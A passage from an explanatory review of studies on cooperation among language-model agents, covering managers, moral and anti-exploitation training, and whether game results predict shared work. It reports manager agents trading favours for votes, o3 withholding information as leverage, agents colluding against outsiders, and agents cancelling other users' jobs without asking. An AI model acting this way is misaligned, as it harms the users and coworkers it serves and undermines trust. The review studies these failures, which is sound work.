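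Contracts and mediators also depend on someone to enforce them. In the experiment, a program collected every payment and carried out every mediator's plan exactly as written. Outside a game, a contract needs a way to verify what each agent did and an authority that can make agents pay. Agents working for different companies or in different countries may have neither. Tewolde's team also acknowledges that players often cannot transfer what they value to one another. Repetition and reputation don't require enforceable payments, but they did worst of the mechanisms in the public goods game.

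The researchers also warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders.

### Putting a model in charge

A contract applies its rules automatically, whereas a manager has to decide whom to reward and punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested managers in a 20-round public goods game with five players, 20 tokens per player and an MPCR of 0.32. Agents were told to maximise their own earnings. Each round, the manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from another player, and each token spent on rewards gave another player 3. In some games the manager was permanent, in others the role rotated, and in others the group elected a manager every five rounds.

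Most of the apparent effect of managers came from communication. The groups with managers could also exchange messages, while the comparison groups could not. Grok 3 contributed something in 16 percent of decisions in the comparison groups and 100 percent in the groups with managers. In a separate test without managers, messages alone raised this share from 4.5 to 95 percent and Grok's average contribution from 0.4 to 19.0 tokens. Qwen Plus's share rose from 0 to 62 percent with messages alone, and was between 56 and 76 percent with messages and a manager.

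This is surprising because messages do not change the payoffs, which is why Tewolde and colleagues exclude non-binding talk from their mechanisms. However, Seyedin's groups played repeatedly, so messages may have helped them reach a cooperative equilibrium that repetition had already made possible.

Groups that mixed five models give a fairer test because their agents could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. With elected managers, agents contributed in 99 to 100 percent of decisions. Without managers, they contributed in 99.5 percent of decisions in the one mix that excluded Qwen and in 80.5 to 90 percent in the five that included it. An elected manager seems to help most when the group contains a habitual free-rider. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one such agent but not two. Their results are less clear, since the mix that included Qwen but not Grok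 reached only 85.5 percent without a manager.

All of these rates should be read cautiously. An agent counts as cooperating if it contributes anything, so GPT-4o scored almost 100 percent while contributing half its tokens. Each condition also had only two to five trials. Gemini's rate in the condition without messages or managers was 96 percent in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another, which suggests that chance alone can produce large differences.

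Even so, these managers look more useful than the peer punishment in Bin Tareaf's and Teo's experiments, which did not raise contributions. The managers may not have needed to punish much. When a manager from one model family led four workers from another, no manager spent anything on punishments or rewards, yet Qwen workers contributed in more than 90 percent of decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise found that models that could sanction others mostly avoided punishment.

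Using a manager instead of a prompt to sustain cooperation shifts some of the problem to the manager's own incentives. Two of the six models privately offered favours for votes when the manager's job was unpaid, and five did so when it paid 5 tokens a round. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48.

### Training a model to follow a moral rule

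Training changes the model itself, so its effect can persist when a user leaves out the prosocial prompt. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earn a high reward. Each version of the model learned from a different reward:

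- The selfish version received its own points from the game.
- The utilitarian version received both players' points added together.
- The deontological version lost 3 points whenever it defected after its opponent had cooperated, and otherwise received nothing.
- A fourth version received its own points minus the same penalty.

In the main experiment, the model played against a tit-for-tat program. The selfish version learned to defect, the utilitarian version learned to cooperate, and the deontological version almost completely stopped defecting against cooperators. Throughout training, the prompt included an instruction to make the choice that would achieve the highest possible score. The moral rewards overrode this selfish instruction, but the model might respond differently to one it wasn't trained with.

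The researchers then tested the models in four other two-player games: the stag hunt, Chicken (a relative of the crossroads game), Battle of the Sexes, and a coordination game in which both players do best if both defect. They used new labels for the options and an opponent that chose at random. The deontological version rarely broke its rule in any game. The utilitarian version nearly always cooperated, even in the last game, where defecting would have produced a higher total payoff.

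The model trained on the utilitarian reward, which was the players' total payoff, learned a habit of cooperating because cooperation was always the right answer in its training game. This is a failure of transfer, but researchers who count only cooperative choices could mistake it for a success. Training on a broader set of games, including some in which cooperation is harmful, might have taught the model to compare payoffs.

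The model's behaviour also changed when the researchers reused the training labels but swapped their meanings, which suggests that it had partly learned which word to output. *MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the training and test games are too alike to prove that the moral rule generalises. All the test games had two players, two options and the same kind of payoff table.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a simpler method that needs no repeated play during training. GPT-4o learns from examples of the best choices for a selfish or a moral player. These examples also come from a single two-player game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, which is a narrow basis for learning a general principle.

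### Training a model to resist exploitation

Training a model to raise everyone's payoff can make it easy for selfish agents to exploit. Backmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which moral constraints encouraged cooperation but made models more vulnerable to selfish agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to cooperate with cooperators without letting others exploit them.

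The agents played three repeated two-player games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels. In the second, players divided hats, books and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. In the third, Trust-and-Split, they divided coins. Each player was privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand valued each coin ten times as much as the other did. The players exchanged messages to work out who valued the coins more, and then each proposed a division. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them each round.

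Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model greedy in all three games, even those that had started out fairly cooperative. This supports the warning by Tewolde's team that optimisation pressure can undo cooperative behaviour. The researchers' alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes how training weighs each action:

weight = own advantage now + *c* × partner's advantage now × discounted sum of own past advantages.

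An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and *c* is a positive constant. The second term encourages actions that help the agent's partner if the agent has done well recently, and actions that hurt the partner if it has done badly. The agent can therefore learn to reciprocate without a hand-written rule. When *c* was set to zero, the agents became greedy again.

The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

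| What the agent learned from | Payoff with its own kind | Payoff against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' rewards added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the total reward did best with one another but badly against a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were harder to exploit. They were not entirely fair, since they earned 44.9 points against unconditional cooperators, who earned 37.1. When the researchers trained a new agent specifically to beat one of them, it learned to cooperate instead. Agents trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did learn to exploit it.

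This study also includes a rare direct comparison of prompting and training. The researchers prompted an untrained model to use strategies similar to tit-for-tat. The prompt worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, while Advantage Alignment mostly did. Reciprocating is harder when a player has to judge whether a proposed division or a message counts as cooperation. However, the comparison gives training an advantage, because each trained agent had already practised the game used to test it.

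Piche and colleagues tested their agents with new partners but not in new games. Even in the training game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour. When they applied the method to a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

Training agents against a wide variety of partners is simpler and may be enough. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained this way learned to cooperate without any special term for the partner's interests. Without that term, Piche's agents still became greedy when they trained against older versions of themselves, but these versions may have been too similar to provide much variety.

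### Does training transfer to groups?

Neither of the two main training studies included a game with more than two players. The best evidence from a larger population comes from *You Only Align Once* (2026), which trained Qwen3-14B on the Red-Black Game, a negotiation exercise based on the prisoner's dilemma. It then placed 100 copies, without further training, in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade. When prompted to exploit others, the trained agents completed 91.5 percent of trades successfully, compared with 21.6 percent for 100 untrained copies given the same prompt.

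That is strong evidence that the effects of training can persist both in a new setting and under a hostile prompt. But agents in Sugarscape trade in pairs, and a successful trade can benefit both sides. An agent that has learned to trade well may still free-ride in a public goods game.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues came closer to the missing test. They trained Mistral-7B on a three-player public goods game, which raised cooperation in three other games. But nearly all the training examples ended in cooperation, so the training has the same weakness as the utilitarian reward. A better test would include a public goods game in which contributing harms the group.

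### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | Main cost | Who must agree | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A few lines of text | Each agent's user or developer | Mixed across games, mostly from older models |
| Repetition and reputation | Lasting identities and reliable records | Whoever runs the platform | Repetition helped in every game and reputation in all but the traveller's dilemma, though both helped much less in the three-player game than in the prisoner's dilemma |
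| Mediators and contracts | A trusted program or enforceable payments | Every player, for full cooperation | Strong across four dilemmas, but contracts did worst in the stag hunt |
| Managers | Monitoring and a budget for sanctions | Whoever sets up the group | Tested in one kind of public goods game |
| Training | Computing time and the ability to alter the model | The model's developer, or a user who can retrain it | Good in some two-player games, with little evidence from groups |

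Prompts are the easiest approach to try and the easiest to remove. Training a small model can take little computing power (Tennant's team used a single graphics card for each run), but developers still have to check that it has not taught the model a habit that causes harm in other settings. Training is also a limited safeguard because it can be reversed. Tennant and colleagues taught a model to be selfish, then largely reversed the effect with 500 rounds of moral training. A user with access to the model's parameters might be able to undo moral training just as easily.

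Institutions are the only approach here that does not require agents to care about one another, so they are the best choice when the agents belong to rivals and a platform can enforce the rules. They are less useful when agents meet once, leave no record and cannot make binding agreements. Cooperation then has to come from prosocial prompts or training, and a selfish user can still bring an agent that has neither.

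## Do game results predict how agents behave in shared work?

Game results predict how agents behave in shared work only loosely. Across models, choices in short games correlate with how well teams of agents write scientific reports, but the more cooperative choice is often associated with a worse report. Agents also fail at shared work for reasons that most games leave out, such as acting before they have read a message or leaving a problem for someone else to fix.

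### From six games to a scientific report

Kumar and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, played six games in two groups of five copies:

- **Weakest link:** Efforts run from 0 to 10, and the lowest one across both groups counts.
- **Public goods:** Each player divides 10 tokens between itself, its group's pot (multiplied by 2) and a pot for all ten players (multiplied by 1.5).
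- **Commons:** Each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The program triples what is left and shares it equally, so taking a token gains the player 0.7 and costs the whole group 2.
- **Commons with punishment:** Players can also pay 1 token to take 2 from a member of their own group.
- **Collective risk:** The players must contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50 percent chance of losing their savings.
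- **O-Ring:** Each player takes up to 10 units from a shared pool, at its own expense, to put into its team's work. One member who puts in nothing reduces the team's output to zero.

The same models then worked as research teams. Four teams of two or three agents took turns to describe a dataset, build a model, evaluate it and write a report, all drawing on one shared budget for the text they wrote. The data were synthetic, so the right answers were known. GPT-5.4 Mini graded the reports from 17,388 runs for accuracy, quality (the rigour of the methods and presentation) and completeness.

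Kumar and colleagues estimate how much each grade changes when a model's average choice in one game is one standard deviation higher and its choices in the other five games stay the same. They do not give a single correlation. The table converts the estimates to points out of 100.

| Higher average in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
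| Public goods, given to own group | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |
| Collective risk, contributed | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| O-Ring, units taken | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Commons, tokens taken | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| Commons with punishment, tokens taken | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |

The estimates control for model size, whether the model reasons at length, and three benchmark scores (instruction following, general knowledge and mathematics). They also control for the task, budget, team size and prompt. Judging by the study's intervals, only the +4.3 estimate could easily be zero.

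The two games closest to this report's subject give mixed results. Models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and much less complete reports, although the grader rated the quality of those reports higher. The public goods result has a further problem, because the published prompt for a group of five describes the pot as split among eight members. Under that description, a model would get back 0.25 tokens for each token it gave, instead of 0.4.

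Withdrawals in the O-Ring game were the most consistent predictor, with higher withdrawals associated with lower grades on all three measures, but it is unclear what withdrawals measure. If all ten players take 5 units, both teams fail and everyone loses 5 points. If all take 6, both teams succeed and each player ends up with 14 points. If all take 10, the teams still succeed, but each player ends up with only 10 points. Players can therefore do worse by taking too little or too much, and an average doesn't show which mistake a model made. The paper interprets high withdrawals both as draining a shared resource and as disengaging from the team, which are nearly opposite behaviours.

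The two largest numbers in the table can also mislead, because the two commons games measure nearly the same behaviour. A regression can give two such measures large opposite effects that mostly cancel. A model that took one standard deviation more in both games would gain about 13 points in quality, not 65. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the game behaviour separately from the grades, the two effects shrank to +42 and −26.

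### What a correlation across models can show

This kind of correlation can help a developer choose between models if it holds for models outside the sample. Kumar and colleagues fitted and measured it on the same 41 models. They had 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model's game scores are the same under all conditions, so the evidence on games comes from 41 cases. Their equation has no term for other lasting differences between models, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

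A third factor could also cause both results. For example, careful training on long tasks with tools might improve a model's reports and change its play in games, without either affecting the other. Controlling for benchmark scores reduces this problem but can't remove it, so Kumar and colleagues call their finding a predictive association.

The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if a prompt made one model play more cooperatively. The study provides some evidence on this from its test of a theory-of-mind prompt. The prompt moved play about 3.5 percent of the way from the selfish benchmark towards the group's best outcome. In the research teams, it raised completeness by 2.3 points and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. In a matched set of 1,159 runs, it did not significantly change how work passed between teams.

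Some scores may not reflect cooperation. Several small models chose nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, which looks like ideal cooperation. But they also took nearly the maximum from the commons, and they contributed about 9 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where an equal share is 1 token. A tendency to pick large numbers would produce all three results.

### When helping costs nothing

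Many tasks at work involve no sacrifice, such as sending a colleague a figure they have asked for. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies this kind of help in a simulated company. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds. Each always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send as much information as they liked without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

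A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work immediately. The table gives the models' results as a percentage of that total. In one condition, a program made the agents' requests, and in another it answered them. In two others, the agents did everything themselves but had either an explicit protocol (ask, send when asked, submit when ready) or a bonus worth 10 percent of a task for each piece they sent.

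| Model | Normal | Program makes requests | Program answers requests | Protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
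| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld help, because they did well only when a program answered the requests. The evidence is strong for o3. It wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39 percent of its private notes, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini also wrote about trades and answered only 45 percent of requests. The evidence against o3-mini is weak, since it normally answered 95 percent of requests and almost never wrote about withholding. It did much worse when a program made the requests, but in that condition it also failed to submit many tasks it could have finished.

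A free-rider in a public goods game gains by not contributing, whereas an agent that ignores a request here gains nothing, since it would still have the information after sending it. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent, and one that cared even slightly about the others would send it. The dominance argument that explains free-riding therefore can't explain the withholding. Some models seem to have treated the job as a negotiation or a contest, perhaps because the prompt displayed every agent's revenue. Hiding the revenues, along with public notices and the agents' earlier notes, helped most models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's result from 65 to 55 percent.

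The protocol helped every model, and all except o3 did at least as well with it as with the bonus. The original prompt already stated a collective goal, so the gain came from spelling out what the goal required. The two interventions do not separate incompetence from unwillingness as clearly as Yadav and colleagues suggest. They describe the protocol as a remedy for incompetence and the bonus as one for unwillingness, but the protocol tells agents to send what others ask for, and it nearly doubled the output of GPT-5-mini, one of the models they classify as unwilling.

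They also conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, because the models' scores on a public leaderboard correlated at only 0.16 with their results. But they tested only eight models, all since replaced by newer ones. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

### When no agent owns the problem

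Agents with a common goal can also neglect work that falls between their individual tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine copies, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

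Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12 to 17 for the other four. Even a model's result on one realistic team task therefore did not predict its result on the other.

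Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the sepsis teams. The table shows each change's gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of cases caught, averaged across models. The last column shows the gain that remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
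|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 32 | 12 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, which is consistent with diffusion of responsibility. The programmers stayed within their own modules, so often nobody checked the whole system. The safety lead, a programmer with the authority to fix anything, took on that job. The manager's safety requirements document seems instead to have made each agent's own decisions more cautious, but by itself it helped only modestly and inconsistently. The group chat's gain was not statistically significant, and having agents review one another's work did not close the gap with the single agent.

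The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the lead helped. A Claude model labelled the transcripts after learning how each run turned out, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The study also treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, which is a value judgement.

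One of the failed changes, directly relevant to prosocial prompts, was telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This did not reliably close the sepsis gap, but giving the job to one programmer usually did. As in the bar game, giving every agent the same instructions does not determine which one should act.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

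When agents work for different people, their goals can conflict as well. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for releasing code, or a group order or booking. The table shows results for two Claude models when the separate agents could exchange messages. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking anyone who lost a slot. The other figures are percentages of the best possible value.

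| Shared resource | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Code release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |

For group orders and bookings, the shared agent was about twice as likely as the separate agents to honour a particular user's request. But the shared agent had better information, because it saw every request in one place, and it made the decisions alone, so the difference doesn't show that the separate agents were selfish.

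The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, and runs where this happened usually had higher total value. A score for group welfare would reward that behaviour, even though few users would accept it.

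Group orders and bookings often went wrong because the agent placing the order had not yet seen the user's request. The request had been sent to that agent in at least 94 percent of runs, but it was in the agent's prompt at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun without the block. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, although a lead told to rank jobs by value had worked very well with the computing budget.

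Instructions worked best in the clinic, where they were specific. They told agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, above the shared agent's results without those instructions. The instructions did not ask agents to care about others, and they would be useless in a different workplace.

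### When people know that others may use AI

Many shared jobs also involve people, whose behaviour can change before any agent acts. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had people at the University of Bonn play the standard four-player public goods game once and then a weakest-link game once. Participants in the main comparison were not allowed to use AI themselves. Half knew that nobody in their group could use it, and the other half knew that some of the others might.

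Those who knew that others might use AI contributed 7.39 tokens out of 20, compared with 9.53 in the other half. In the weakest-link game, they chose 10.4 hours of effort out of 20, compared with 12.62. These are drops of 22 and 18 percent. (The paper's figures of 29 and 21 percent divide by the lower number.)

Participants expected less effort from the others in the weakest-link game. Atella-Suri and Kube had thought that AI might increase effort there, because players with good advice would see that everyone gains from high effort. An extra hour costs 1 coin and returns 1.6 if the other three players match it, so a player needs to be 62.5 percent confident that they will, and a small loss of confidence can lower effort. The share of conditional cooperators stayed about the same, which suggests that people's expectations and sense of the norm changed more than their willingness to reciprocate.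 Since everyone played the public goods game first, some of the weakest-link result may have carried over from it.

In two-player games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people cooperated and coordinated less when ChatGPT decided for their partner. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how members behave rather than on whether they are human or AI. The findings may be compatible, because people who play only once have not seen how their partner behaves and must rely on what they believe about AI.

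### Using a game score before deployment

A short game is most useful for deciding which models to test further. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, running all six games once took a median of 1.5 minutes, and one research run took 10.4 minutes. They recommend repeating the games about 20 times for a reliable score, which takes about as long as three research runs. A developer whose real task takes ten minutes might as well test the task itself. Games save far more compute on work like that in *Worse Together*, where running 74 scenarios once with Opus 5 teams used about 3.4 billion tokens.

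A game used to predict how an agent will do a job should have the same main difficulty as the job. A model that empties a common pool despite being told to maximise the group's total needs closer testing before it shares a budget. A high score in a weakest-link game is weak evidence about whether the model would overspend that budget, and neither game tests whether an agent reads its messages before it acts.

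A good score alone does not justify deployment. That decision should rest on a trial that uses the same mix of models, number of users, messaging software and instructions as the planned system, and compares it with a single shared agent where possible. The trial should record what each user gets as well as the total, since a team can raise the total by cancelling somebody's work.
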